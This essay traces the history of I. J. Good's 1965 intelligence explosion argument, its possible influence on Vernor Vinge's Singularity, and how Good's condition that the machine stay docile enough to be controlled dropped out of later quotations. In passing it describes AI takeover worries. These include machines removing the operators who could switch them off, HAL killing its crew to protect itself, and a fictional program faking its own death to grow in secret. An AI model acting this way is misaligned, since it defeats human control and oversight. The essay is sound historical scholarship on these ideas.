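A total citation count for Good's paper would be little evidence of how often it was cited before 1993, because most of the citations could be later. Yearly counts would still need to be compared with those of other papers. In the mid-1960s, the average scientific paper received about one citation a year, and about a third of all papers received none in any given year. At that rate, Good's paper would have needed about 28 citations by 1993 to be average, and several years without citations wouldn't show that it had been forgotten.

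Citation researchers use the term "delayed recognition" for papers that scientists ignore at first and value later. In The Scientist's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, a team searched 450,000 articles for ones that other scientists had rarely cited for five years and then cited heavily over the next fifteen. "Heavily" meant at least 50 citations, or ten times a figure based on the journal's usual citation rate. The team warned that real cases are rare. But the test covered only a paper's first twenty years, which ended in about 1985 for Good's paper, so the rarity of delayed recognition is no argument against a revival after 1993.

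Anyone counting citations of Good's paper would also have to read them, because the paper covers many subjects besides the intelligence explosion. Good gave about four pages to ultraintelligent machines and their value, and twenty to "cell assemblies". The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that brain cells often active together form a group that works as a unit of thought. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, to this theory and used them to explain memory and meaning. He also wrote eleven pages on recall and information retrieval, where one of the main difficulties was estimating the probability of something that has never happened. A psychologist could have cited the paper on brain cells, or a statistician on rare events, without noticing the intelligence explosion argument.

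The abstract of Good's paper wouldn't have helped readers notice the intelligence explosion argument. It contains the definition of an ultraintelligent machine and the remark that such a machine could design even better ones, but the rest is about the brain. It leaves out the intelligence explosion, the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, and the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

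The best evidence that specialists still read Good's paper for its social content is a five-day meeting in June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where ten men, nearly all of them AI researchers, discussed the social implications of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, organised the meeting and chose the background reading. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archives of the meeting to show that the reading included Good's paper.

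Powell points out that Good only touched on ethical problems and was mainly interested in theories that might help build the machine. She takes Michie's choice as a sign that he favoured work by friends and colleagues. Michie and Good had been close friends at Bletchley Park, so Michie would probably have known the paper even if everyone else had forgotten it. Still, he thought it worth recommending to a group that included John McCarthy, a founder of AI research.

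The group doesn't seem to have taken up Good's main argument. Powell lists the risks in an unpublished outline of the meeting, and they include:

- people losing control because they can't understand complex systems
- automatic networks running cities with no regard for human values
- political megalomaniacs using intelligent machines
- cut-throat competition between countries.

None of these requires machines that design better machines. In Good's argument, people fall behind because the machines keep improving, whereas the group feared that people would lose track of systems they had built themselves.

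Good's hope of getting help from the machine has a closer parallel in the group's proposal for research on programs that could understand other programs. McCarthy also wrote in his planned speech that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies. He gave this as a reason to wait, since it was "too early to speculate" and people would be better equipped later. Good had also hoped that machines could solve the problems they caused, but only on the condition that they were docile. Powell doesn't report that anyone at the meeting set that condition.

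In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) described the meeting for readers of *Nature*. He also reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. So in 1972 the idea of a machine takeover was familiar enough to include in a questionnaire, and a large minority of the experts polled took it seriously.

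But Michie didn't explain how a takeover might happen. The only explosion in his article is the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. None of his 42 references is to Good, although he had given Good's paper to his colleagues as background reading only eight months earlier. A citation count would miss Michie, one of the few people who certainly knew the paper.

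Julius Lukasiewicz, who published "The Ignorance Explosion" in 1974, was probably another reader. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that human survival "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", or that the machine might take over and "render the human race redundant". He took the first half almost word for word from Good's opening sentence, two pages before the famous three-sentence explosion passage. The word "redundant" matches a warning Good gives a page after that passage. Neither is in the explosion passage itself, so Lukasiewicz had probably read at least the beginning of the paper.

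The paper had therefore not been forgotten by the mid-1970s, at least among people who wrote about intelligent machines. The evidence for the next eighteen years is much thinner, and readers may well have stopped using the paper. A year-by-year search of a citation index would test this. If authors in the 1980s regularly cited Good for the intelligence explosion, Vinge was only repeating a well-known passage. If they cited him only for his theory of the brain, or not at all, it is much more likely that Vinge revived a neglected one.

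### Good's other attempts

Good spread the idea through more than one publication. He had published the argument in 1959, and in 1965 he also wrote "Logic of Man and Machine" for *New Scientist*, a magazine for the general public. In *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, Toon (2016) describes the article as a reply to the common belief that no machine could be as intelligent as a person. Good answered that human intelligence has limits too, and that people could eventually build a machine to match or exceed it.

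This is the first premise of the intelligence explosion, but people could accept it without expecting an explosion. They might think that engineers would build a machine slightly cleverer than themselves and then make no further progress. Toon takes the explosion passage and the docility clause from the technical paper, so his account doesn't show that Good presented either to *New Scientist* readers.

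In 1970 Good returned to the subject in a survey of the past and future of computers. He sorted the computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and mentioned that he had already published the argument for an ultraintelligent machine. He expressed the concern behind the docility clause more strongly than in 1965, describing how a machine might get rid of the operators who could switch it off. But the paper seems to have attracted attention mainly for what it revealed about his secret wartime work, and his proposed association for dealing with the dangers apparently came to nothing.

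By 1982 Good sounded resigned. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* includes his explanation of why people had written so little about ethical machines: "The urgent drives out the important". He had followed the subject for over twenty years and was well placed to know. But writers often feel that their subject is neglected, and his complaint was about machine ethics, which was only part of his 1965 argument. Other people could have been discussing the intelligence explosion while ignoring the ethics.

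### Clarke and the mass audience

Far more people saw *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) than read anything by Good. Good had advised Kubrick on the film, but it doesn't include the intelligence explosion argument. HAL kills most of the crew to protect itself and the mission, but it doesn't design a more intelligent machine. The film gave audiences no reason to look up Good.

Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, did name Good in *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay in the December 1968 issue of *Playboy*. He introduced Good as a scientist who had "given much thought" to the matter. *Playboy* sold millions of copies a month, so the essay probably reached more people than all of Good's own writings on the subject combined.

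Clarke expected machines to pass the human level and then improve themselves in a kind of chain reaction. Each new generation of computers might by then take only a few months, and after a very few generations there would be "a mental explosion". He reported Good's belief that the survival of civilisation might depend on building such machines. Clarke explained that machines more intelligent than people can answer all our questions and solve all our problems, a reason Good had left out of his opening paragraph.

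Clarke then quoted Good's sentence about the last invention, but ended it with a full stop before the clause requiring the machine to be docile. The shorter sentence suited his theme, since he called "need" the operative word and asked what people would do once they no longer needed to invent or work. The omitted clause would have raised the different question of whether people would still be in charge.

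Clarke also showed that Good saw danger as well as promise. He quoted another remark of Good's, that building an ultraintelligent machine would be "playing with fire", and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that this time people might be the other animals. Earlier in the essay he quoted Minsky's doubt about whether people could keep "some sort of control of the machines, assuming that we would want to", and called the last phrase ominous. Near the end he retold a Fredric Brown story in which a supercomputer makes sure that nobody can cut off its power and then announces that it is God.

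*Playboy*'s readers therefore learned that control might be a problem, but not that Good had made it a condition of his most famous claim, or that he had suggested the machine might tell people how to control it. Clarke expected people and machines to live side by side for centuries, with the machines pursuing aims that would eventually become "wholly incomprehensible to us". Vinge later took a similar view.

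### Two phrases with different luck

Clarke used the term "ultraintelligent machine" several times but never wrote "intelligence explosion", although he came close with "mental explosion". The first term also appears without the second in the passage by Lukasiewicz that Muehlhauser quotes, and in the abstracts of Good's 1965 and 1970 papers.

"Ultraintelligent machine" probably became better known than "intelligence explosion" because Good put it in his title, so anyone who saw the paper in a bibliography learned the term. Readers had to open the book to find "intelligence explosion", which he introduced in quotation marks on the third page. An ultraintelligent machine is also easy to picture, and the term is useful even to a writer who doubts that one such machine would lead to another.

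Two popular books of 1979 might show that both phrases lasted longer. Christopher Evans, a British psychologist and computer scientist, published *The Mighty Micro* (*The Micro Millennium* in the United States) and presented a six-part television series based on it. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Evans, Christopher*, he had been science editor of the magazine *New Worlds* from 1967 to 1969, so he had worked in both computing and science fiction, the two fields in which people discussed such machines.

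According to the Afflictor blog post *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway* (2013), the series ran from the mathematician Blaise Pascal to cash machines and announced a "Second Industrial Revolution". The blogger filed the post under Good's name. This weakly suggests that Good came up in the series, but a blogger can choose a label for many reasons. The label also doesn't show whether Evans explained the intelligence explosion or kept the docility clause.

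The other book is Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI. McCorduck had good reason to discuss Good, but that doesn't show that she repeated his argument, let alone his docility condition. If she or Evans quoted the three sentences in full, both phrases and the condition were available in bookshops fourteen years before Vinge's paper. One such quotation would matter more than a dozen citations in technical journals, because a popular book could reach people who never saw the journals.

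The safest conclusion from the available evidence is that "ultraintelligent machine" was still in use in the 1970s, and that the continued use of "intelligence explosion" depended heavily on Good. The docility clause was preserved least well among popular writers, since the only one who certainly quoted Good's sentence to a large audience left out half of it.

### The same idea without Good

The idea that intelligent machines would speed up their own progress was much less likely to be forgotten, because other people could reach it without Good. The clearest case is the American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who worked on how machines could learn general rules from examples. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) set out a series of milestones, including a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. A later milestone was a machine about as good as a person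 at solving problems in several fields, and he wanted computer science to be one of the first of those fields.

Once such a machine exists, people can copy it. Solomonoff supposed that after about ten years there would be ten thousand copies, roughly equal to the whole human community of computer scientists. The machines would then help make computers cheaper, which would lead to more machines.

He put this into two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, starting at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on new artificial members. Then:

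- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. The community grows faster when people spend more or when computing is cheaper.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. Computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community.

Solomonoff chose the constant *A* so that a community of fixed size would double the computing power per dollar every four years, as he thought human scientists were doing. A community twice as large would double it every two years. Combining the equations gives d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because *c* is squared, it becomes infinite in a finite time. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the original community at the starting price, this takes about eleven years.

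Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, saying that such results usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. To show what that would be like, he listed inventions and discoveries of the previous century, from relativity and the car to lasers and computers, and asked people to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

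Solomonoff's argument has the same structure as Good's, except that in his equations the machines become more numerous and cheaper, rather than each being a better designer than the last. He moved closer to Good's version in an afterthought, where he argued that one large machine with many times a person's capacity would be worth far more than the same number of separate scientists. He reasoned that its parts could share everything they knew, while people have to put their thoughts into words.

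Solomonoff had no docility condition either. He hoped that intelligent machines would explain each new technology in terms people could understand and predict the results of social policies. If people still couldn't understand a technology, he thought they would be foolish to use it. He worried that people might feed a machine selected data to get the answer they wanted, and thought it might need "ethical guidelines" when its prediction would affect what people did. He didn't consider that the machine might mislead people for its own purposes, the risk Good's condition was meant to exclude.

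Solomonoff's 1985 paper doesn't mention Good or his two phrases, so a specialist could by then publish an argument for runaway progress without citing Good. Solomonoff may still have heard of him, since Michie, who knew Good, also left him out of an article.

Novelists had similar ideas. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build intelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself enough to take over the world. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program that spreads from computer to computer finds ways to make itself more intelligent, then fakes its own death to grow in secret. Both writers imagined a self-improving machine that isn't docile. They could have come up with the idea without Good's paper, since self-improvement makes a story about an intelligent machine more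 exciting.

Hans Moravec, a robot builder who later spoke at the same NASA symposium as Vinge, made a claim close to Good's opening sentence in *Mind Children* (1988). In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec admitted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but argued that people have little choice about building them. He reasoned that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster will strike sooner or later, and that a larger and more capable culture has a better chance of surviving it. Good needed this argument to support his claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But the passage doesn't mention Good, and Moravec accepted the risk from the machines to avoid worse ones, without making docility a condition.

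Two other books of the 1980s might belong here: Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), on building things atom by atom, and John Barrow and Frank Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), on the place of intelligent life in the universe. Muehlhauser's timeline omits both, as well as Evans and McCorduck, but he was listing new ideas, so he had no reason to include an author who only repeated Good. If either book credits Good, his paper still had influence in the 1980s. If neither does, the idea was still in circulation, but more of the people who spread it had probably reached it without him.

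## Did Vinge take the argument from Good or reach it himself?

Vinge published his version of the argument in 1983 but did not quote Good until 1993. He may have built on Good's argument, or he may have reached the idea through his fiction and learned later that Good had reached it first. Because he did eventually quote Good, his case is harder to judge than Solomonoff's. Solomonoff published an argument for runaway progress in 1985 without citing Good, and he may well have worked it out alone.

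Writers who connect the two men tend to present Vinge's argument as derived from Good's. Hanson began his 1998 comment on the Singularity with a few words from Good's paper, then called Vinge's 1993 paper an "elaboration on I.J. Good's reasoning". Barrat calls the intelligence explosion "the first big link in the idea chain" that produced the Singularity. But neither explains how or when Vinge came across Good. Hanson's description is fair in any case, since Vinge could have elaborated on Good's argument even if he had found it only a month earlier.

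### Vinge's own account

In 2003 Blaschke asked Vinge whether his idea of the Singularity had changed since he first began thinking about it. Vinge replied that he had first used the term in 1982 but had written stories about "this sort of thing" starting with "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966. He added, "I've discovered that a statistician named I.J. Good had a paper" on the subject, and called the paper "a very clear-cut job".

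Vinge sounds here as if he had found out that he had a predecessor. Blaschke hadn't asked about Good, so Vinge volunteered the credit. But we can't tell from "I've discovered" when he found Good's paper. He can't have meant 2003, because he had quoted the paper ten years earlier. He could have found it in 1970, long before he used the word "singularity", and still have described it this way. He also wrote his notes on the 1993 paper in 2003, after looking closely at Good's, so he may have had a recent rereading in mind.

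Later in the interview, Vinge said that the idea "arises very naturally" and that people who think about technical progress reach it "for the most part independently". He was talking about people in general and presumably included himself, but he didn't say so.

His other recollections also suggest that the idea was already common. In a 2008 interview published after his death, *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that he first met Moravec at the 1982 conference where he used the term "singularity". Moravec, he recalled, "already knew all this" and objected only to the word, because he intended to take part in the change and expected to understand it as it happened. In another interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he said that the idea of superhuman AI was "intrinsic in stuff" going back at least to the 1950s. He thought the term was the only thing he said on the panel that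 made a special difference.

Vinge therefore claimed credit for the name but not the idea. This makes his account more believable, since he had little to gain by hiding a debt to Good, but it also makes his independence less impressive. A boy who has read a lot of science fiction about thinking machines can work out the next step by himself and still owe much to people he has never heard of. Good, who had been publishing on the subject since the 1950s, may have been one of them.

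Vinge could have corrected Hanson's remark about Good in 1998, when he replied to each commentator in turn. He answered Hanson at length about whether people could understand superhuman minds but didn't address the remark. He may have agreed with it or thought it unimportant. In another reply he named von Neumann as the first person he knew of to use "singularity" for technical progress. Good hadn't used the word, so his absence from that reply doesn't show that Vinge was ignoring him.

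In the same replies Vinge gave a more personal explanation of how he came to the subject. He suspected he had been hoping that "logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fit some kind of inner ...". This matches his memory of wanting supercomputers and effective immortality as a boy, a motive he would have had whether or not he had read Good.

### The writers he named

Marshall asked Vinge which books and films about AI he had found stimulating. Vinge said his great inspirations for ideas about mind were Poul Anderson, Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov, all novelists. He also mentioned Walter M. Miller's "I Made You" (1954), a story about a war robot whose programmed behaviour finally goes beyond its design.

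Good's absence from this list proves very little, because Marshall had asked about fiction. Vinge (2005) included non-fiction in a reading list for a conference on technological change, and put Good's paper first under the heading of what might happen if AI research succeeds. He also thanked Robert Bradbury, apparently for an online copy. But he arranged the list by subject, so the paper's placement doesn't show that Good influenced him.

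Clarke's name is more interesting because he described Good's argument in *Playboy* in December 1968. Vinge could have learned of the argument from that essay, but there is no evidence that he read it. The essay appeared too late to influence "Bookworm, Run!" but early enough to influence everything Vinge wrote about the Singularity in the 1980s.

Vinge once thought he might be the first to write about linking a mind to a computer, but he later listed Anderson's "Kings Who Die", from March 1962, as the earliest such story he knew. He was willing to give up that claim, which is a reason to trust him when he presents Good's work as something he found later.

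Vinge also told Marshall about Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), which anticipated the internet and search engines. He said the story should have influenced him, but "it went right over my head". So even if Vinge read Good's paper in the 1960s, he may not have got the idea from it.

### A memory from the 1960s

The best evidence of an early connection is a note about Good's Meta-Golden Rule in the 1993 paper. Vinge had "the clear recollection of hearing about it sometime in the 1960s" but couldn't find the source. He asked for help on the net, but people sent him only related items, such as an article by G. Harry Stine in the February 1980 issue of *Analog*.

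If Vinge's memory was right, he already knew of Good as someone who thought about superior beings at least thirteen years before the *Omni* essay, so he can't have first come across him while preparing the 1993 paper. But Vinge wrote that he had heard about the rule, and he could have heard about it in conversation without reading anything by Good.

The rule probably isn't in Good's 1965 paper. Vinge looked closely at that paper for his 2003 notes, yet in the same reprint he still says he can't find the reference. So his memory from the 1960s probably isn't of reading about the ultraintelligent machine.

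He may also have remembered the rule correctly but credited the wrong author. People often make this mistake, and more than twenty years had passed. For example, he could have read the rule in a science fiction magazine and attributed it to Good after learning that Good wrote on the subject.

But the note also shows how Vinge could have borrowed from Good without knowing it. By his own account, he remembered one of Good's ideas for decades after losing track of the source. He could also have remembered the idea of machines that design better machines, but forgotten both the source and Good's name. He would then have sincerely believed the idea was his own and said the same things in his interviews.

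### What the 1993 citation can prove

Vinge certainly had the text of some of Good's paper by March 1993, because he quoted two passages from it, but it is unclear whether he had the whole paper. His reference gives the full page range, 31 to 88, which he could have taken from a library catalogue or another author's bibliography. He gave no page number for either quotation, although he cited page 137 of Stent's book on the end of progress.

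The two passages are 45 pages apart, so either Vinge or an author whose quotation he copied had read well beyond the famous paragraph. Vinge's list of sources includes Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Barrow and Tipler's *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. Either book could have led him to Good if it mentions Good. Copying an already shortened quotation would explain why Vinge left some of the cuts unmarked, though he could have made the cuts himself and carelessly failed to mark them.

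The late citation doesn't show that Vinge read Good late. Stories and short magazine columns don't normally have reference lists. Hanson describes the 1993 paper as Vinge's first article on the Singularity, so it was probably his first good opportunity to cite anyone.

The chess teams of people and computers that both men proposed are a better clue. Vinge didn't mention Good's version in his 1993 paper and reported the overlap only in his 2003 notes. He credited Good twice elsewhere in the 1993 paper, so he would probably have credited him for the chess teams if he had known about Good's proposal. Most likely he hadn't yet read all of Good's paper carefully, and the two men had thought of the teams separately. If so, they could also have reached the intelligence explosion argument separately.

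### How independent Vinge was

Vinge had part of the idea before he could have read Good's 1965 paper. In 1962, while still at school, he was planning "Bookworm, Run!", a story about using a computer to raise intelligence. Good had already published his argument in 1959, but in a technical paper on perceptrons that a schoolboy is unlikely to have read. However, nobody in the story uses greater intelligence to create still greater intelligence, so it shows only that Vinge was interested in superhuman minds early, not that he had thought of an intelligence explosion.

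The runaway appears clearly in *Marooned in Realtime* in 1986, when Good's paper had been in libraries for about twenty years. The dates no longer rule out borrowing, so we have to look for resemblances. When Lukasiewicz borrowed from Good in 1974, he repeated the paper's first sentence almost word for word. Vinge's *Omni* passage doesn't repeat Good's wording this way. In the novel, people make themselves more intelligent and the pace of change increases, whereas Good's explosion comes from machines designing machines.

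Even in 1993, Vinge explained the runaway through his own comparison between human thought and natural selection before he quoted Good. Someone who had learned the argument from Good would more naturally have begun with Good's point that designing machines is itself intellectual work.

Vinge probably reached the main idea himself. He had probably heard of Good in the 1960s, and at some point before the 1993 symposium he read at least parts of Good's 1965 paper or long quotations from it. The case for his independence is strong for the idea that superhuman intelligence would transform the world, but weaker for the idea that machines would design ever more intelligent machines. Good could still have influenced him indirectly, through Arthur C. Clarke or through the researchers and writers Vinge met.

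### What would settle it

Vinge doesn't say when or how he first read Good's paper in the 1993 paper, the 1998 replies, the 2003 notes or the 2005 talk. The published interviews with Blaschke, Marshall, Orban and Lightspeed don't contain an answer either. He may have given one in a recorded conversation. Danaylov (2011), in *Vernor Vinge*, introduces a podcast of more than an hour that covers the story behind the term and the 1993 paper. Singularity Weblog also points to an interview by Adam Ford that covers "how the concept came to Vernor". But even a clear answer there would be a recollection from decades later, so documents from the time would be better evidence:

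- **The request for help on the net.** Vinge asked about the Meta-Golden Rule before he finished the 1993 paper. If anyone kept a copy, it would have a date and might mention what else he had read by Good.
- **Drafts of the 1993 paper.** Vinge discussed a draft with John Carroll, a colleague at his university, and Howard Davidson, who worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems. If the draft doesn't mention Good, Vinge probably added him late, perhaps because a reader suggested it.
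- **Letters.** Good was still teaching at Virginia Tech in 1993 and could have told Vinge where the rule came from. Barrat reports that Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, looked after his papers, which would be the obvious place to look for a letter from Vinge. The two men might also have compared notes in 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the Singularity, but Good was not among the thirteen who did.
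- **A recording of the 1982 panel.** Vinge remembered Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and Jim Hogan being there. If any of them mentioned Good's argument, then Vinge knew of it before he wrote the *Omni* essay. If nobody did, that would prove little, because people on panels seldom give their sources.

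## Did the 1993 paper bring Good back to readers?

In 1993, Vinge brought the main argument of Good's 1965 paper to new readers. Most people who wrote about Vinge's paper over the next few years ignored Good. About twenty years later, though, Good's passage on the intelligence explosion had become a standard quotation, probably in part because of Vinge.

### How Vinge's paper travelled

Few people would have found the paper where it first appeared, in a 274-page volume of symposium proceedings that NASA printed. Readers could also get the volume from NASA's technical reports server. The paper reached a wider public through *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine that grew out of Stewart Brand's countercultural guide to tools and ideas, the *Whole Earth Catalog*.

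Brand guest-edited the summer 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. In his introduction to Vinge's article, he wrote that the idea of a singularity had haunted him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*, so he had asked Vinge to write about it for that issue. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject in Ohio, and later sent a revised version, which appeared in the winter issue.

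The magazine got the article because an editor had read a novel. Brand's introduction praises Vinge's fiction and doesn't mention Good. Brand also says he can't think of another technical paper with so many references to science fiction.

According to the contents list of *Whole Earth Review* (1993), the article is on page 88, followed by reviews of two of Vinge's books on page 95 and a response by the neurobiologist William Calvin, "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition", on page 96. The issue was mainly about the sexual abuse of children, with other articles on schools, corporations and French farming. Many subscribers must have come across Good's argument without looking for anything about intelligent machines.

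Vinge let anyone reproduce the article for noncommercial purposes if they copied all of it, including the permission notice. Anyone who obeyed the notice therefore had to keep Good's docility clause. Copies were posted on a robotics site at Carnegie Mellon University and on a Hungarian site, among others. Both have the same stray spaces in "nat ure", "predic ted" and "mi ght", so they must come from the same electronic text. The Carnegie Mellon copy has a small number after Good's name, pointing to the reference for his paper, but the Hungarian copy is missing that number.

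Vinge wrote on his web page that he had been told of translations into Belorussian and Punjabi. Judging by their addresses, the host sites dealt in web hosting and discount codes, so the translations are poor evidence that many people read him in those languages.

In 1995 *Wired* published *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Vinge by Kevin Kelly, the magazine's executive editor, who had edited *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990. Vinge told him that if people made machines as smart as humans, it was "only a small leap" to imagine that they would soon make, "or cause to be made", machines smarter than any human. The phrase "or cause to be made" could include Good's mechanism, in which machines do the designing. But Vinge mentioned neither Good nor the chance that the machines might be docile, and went straight on to the end of the human era. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, which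 collects early predictions about the internet, includes this answer word for word. So a short version of the idea that did not mention Good was circulating alongside the paper.

### The 1998 discussion

The discussion Hanson organised in 1998 gives some idea of what readers had taken from Vinge. Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to test any one claim, so he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Each could write up to 1,500 words, according to his announcement, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998).

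Thirteen people sent comments, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could then join the discussion for two weeks from 6 September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Vinge and the commentators were to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line. Hanson reported in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (1998) that Vinge had warned his university work might make his answers slow or brief.

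Good was one of the 34. Hanson may have taken Good's name from Vinge's paper, since he also invited Drexler, Minsky, Moravec, Stent and Tipler, whose work Vinge had discussed or listed there. None of the six wrote a comment. Good was 81 by then, and Hanson didn't report whether Good declined or never answered.

If Good had sent Hanson the remark about extinction from his own biography of that year, everyone in the discussion would have learned that Good had become as gloomy as Vinge.

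Only two of the thirteen comments mention Good, and one of those is Hanson's own. Hanson opened by quoting fragments of Good's paper: the machine that could design better machines, the "intelligence explosion" that would follow, and the forecast that such a machine was "more probable than not" within the century. He left out the sentence about the last invention, including its clause about docility. The cut suited his comment, which was about how fast intelligence could grow and how much people could foresee, not about control.

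The other was by Max More, a philosopher and a leader of the Extropian movement. He wrote that Vinge, "like I.J. Good", expected an immediate intelligence explosion that would transform the world. This describes Vinge's view accurately, but Good hadn't called the explosion immediate.

Other commentators came to the idea through different sources. The physicist Michael Nielsen opened with Vinge's answer from *Wired*, and Yudkowsky traced his interest to reading "True Names". The science fiction writer Damien Broderick did start from the 1993 paper, but quoted its prediction about the end of the human era.

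The other eleven may have noticed Good but not mentioned him, since Hanson had asked them about Vinge and given them little space. But if Vinge's paper had already made Good a standard reference, more of its keenest readers would probably have mentioned him.

Hanson was disappointed with the discussion for a different reason. On 16 September he conceded that he had been wrong to expect Vinge to offer a concept specific enough to hold people's attention. He decided that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans. Good's three sentences might have served Hanson better, because a critic can accept or reject their steps one at a time.

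### Tracing the quotation

Vinge's selection from Good is easy to recognise because he joined the explosion passage to a forecast from 45 pages later and left out Good's opening sentence about human survival. A later author who quotes only from these two places probably took the words from Vinge. Hanson's opening quotation fits this pattern. More didn't quote Good, so his source is harder to guess.

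Writers before and after 1993 also chose different parts of Good's paper:

| Writer | Opening sentence about survival | "Intelligence explosion" | Docility clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, 1968 | Paraphrased | No | No |
| Lukasiewicz, 1974 | Almost word for word | No | No |
| Vinge, 1993 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hanson, 1998 | No | Yes | No |
| Barrat, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| organism.earth, undated | Yes | Yes | No |

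The entry for Lukasiewicz covers only the passage that Muehlhauser quotes. Only the writers from 1993 onwards used Good's name for the explosion. We would expect this if Vinge's choice of passage influenced what people quoted afterwards, but six writers are a very small sample. If McCorduck or Evans turned out to have quoted the explosion passage in 1979, the pattern would look much weaker.

Comparing the number of citations before and after 1993 would be a cruder test. Citations could rise because interest in AI grew, or because more papers were published on every subject. They could also rise because more people quoted Good without reading him. Hanson put "I.J.Good, 1965" under his quotation, but he could have copied every word of it from Vinge.

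### How the docility clause got lost

Vinge kept the docility clause in the NASA paper, in *Whole Earth Review*, and in the reprint with his 2003 notes. Clarke had cut it in *Playboy* 25 years before Vinge quoted it, so Vinge's readers weren't the first to leave it out.

But Vinge may have made the clause easier to overlook. The forecast he added to the explosion passage repeats the claim about the last invention without any condition, so readers of the quotation see the unconditional version second.

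The clause is also easy to cut because it comes at the end of the sentence, and the words before it are complete without it and more memorable. A course page at Roanoke College quotes the sentence from Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* but stops just before the clause, marking the cut with an ellipsis. The page then adds Barrat's own remark that control "isn't a given" and that the machine will have to tell us how to keep control, so the students still got Good's condition, but from Barrat.

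Cutting the clause makes Vinge seem like the first of the two to see any danger. This exaggerates the difference between him and Good, even when the only aim is to shorten the quotation.

### Other ways back to Good

Some later readers didn't depend on Vinge's selection from Good. Barrat also used Good's opening sentence and his unpublished biography, and Muehlhauser (2012) traced Good's warnings from 1959 to 1982. Muehlhauser thought such ideas had changed gradually "as they passed from mind to mind" rather than appearing all at once in a few great men. Vinge hadn't quoted the explosion passage from Good's 1959 lecture, but an online collection of quotations includes it with its page number.

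Other people learned about Good through his war work. The Roanoke College page lists him with links on Bletchley Park, the Enigma machine and Turing. A student who started with codebreaking could find Good's idea of the ultraintelligent machine without having heard of Vinge.

By 2005 the 1965 paper was apparently also online, so anyone curious about Good could read all 58 pages without visiting a library. Many people may still have looked it up because Vinge had quoted it.

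Vinge himself went back to Good's original text for his 2003 notes. In December 2002 the novelist Charles Stross told a mailing list that *Whole Earth Review* was planning an issue on the Singularity for the following spring and had invited Vinge, among others, to write for it. Vinge may have written the notes for that issue, which would have given him a reason to check the shortened quotation he had earlier spread through the same magazine.

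Stross was replying to somebody who had noticed an article in *Esquire* about "Vernor Vinge's Singularity theory" and took it as a sign that the idea was entering the general culture, which it was doing under Vinge's name. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction likewise credits the 1993 paper with the Singularity, an influential concept that many later writers took up.

### What came back

Barrat wrote on Gizmodo that the explosion passage is "rarely left out" of discussions of AI and the Singularity. He may have been exaggerating, but much had changed since 1998, when eleven of the thirteen commentators left Good out. In between, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had reprinted Vinge's paper on his website as *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993), and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had made the intelligence explosion its central concern.

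The timing suggests that Vinge didn't restore Good's reputation by himself. He put the passage where people interested in superhuman machines would see it, and later writers made it famous. Hanson's quotation is the only clear case of someone taking Good's words from Vinge, though there were probably many others.

The passage Vinge quoted did not bring most of Good's paper back to readers. Those who knew the paper only through Vinge would not have learned about the megakeynes, the worry about machines in pain or the warning that the human race might become redundant. The phrase "intelligence explosion" spread most easily. Max More used it in 1998 without quotation marks or a definition, as if his readers already knew it.

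## Is Vinge's Singularity the same claim as Good's intelligence explosion?

Many people who use Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" treat it as another name for the Singularity. Vinge encourages this in his 1993 paper by describing the essence of the Singularity in two different ways. Early on, he writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later he imagines powerful computers that never wake up, and says such a world would lack "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity".

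Vinge's claim is very close to Good's if the runaway is the essence of the Singularity, since he credits Good with capturing "the essence of the runaway". But Vinge also calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, and by that definition one mind cleverer than people would be enough, even if it never built a better one. He kept both statements when he annotated the paper in 2003.

### The two claims side by side

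| | Good's intelligence explosion | Vinge's Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A machine better than any person at every intellectual activity | Any superhuman mind: a machine, a network with its users, a person closely linked to a computer, or a person with an improved brain |
| What drives it | Machines design better machines | Superhuman minds try out ideas much faster, and some of the ideas are for better minds |
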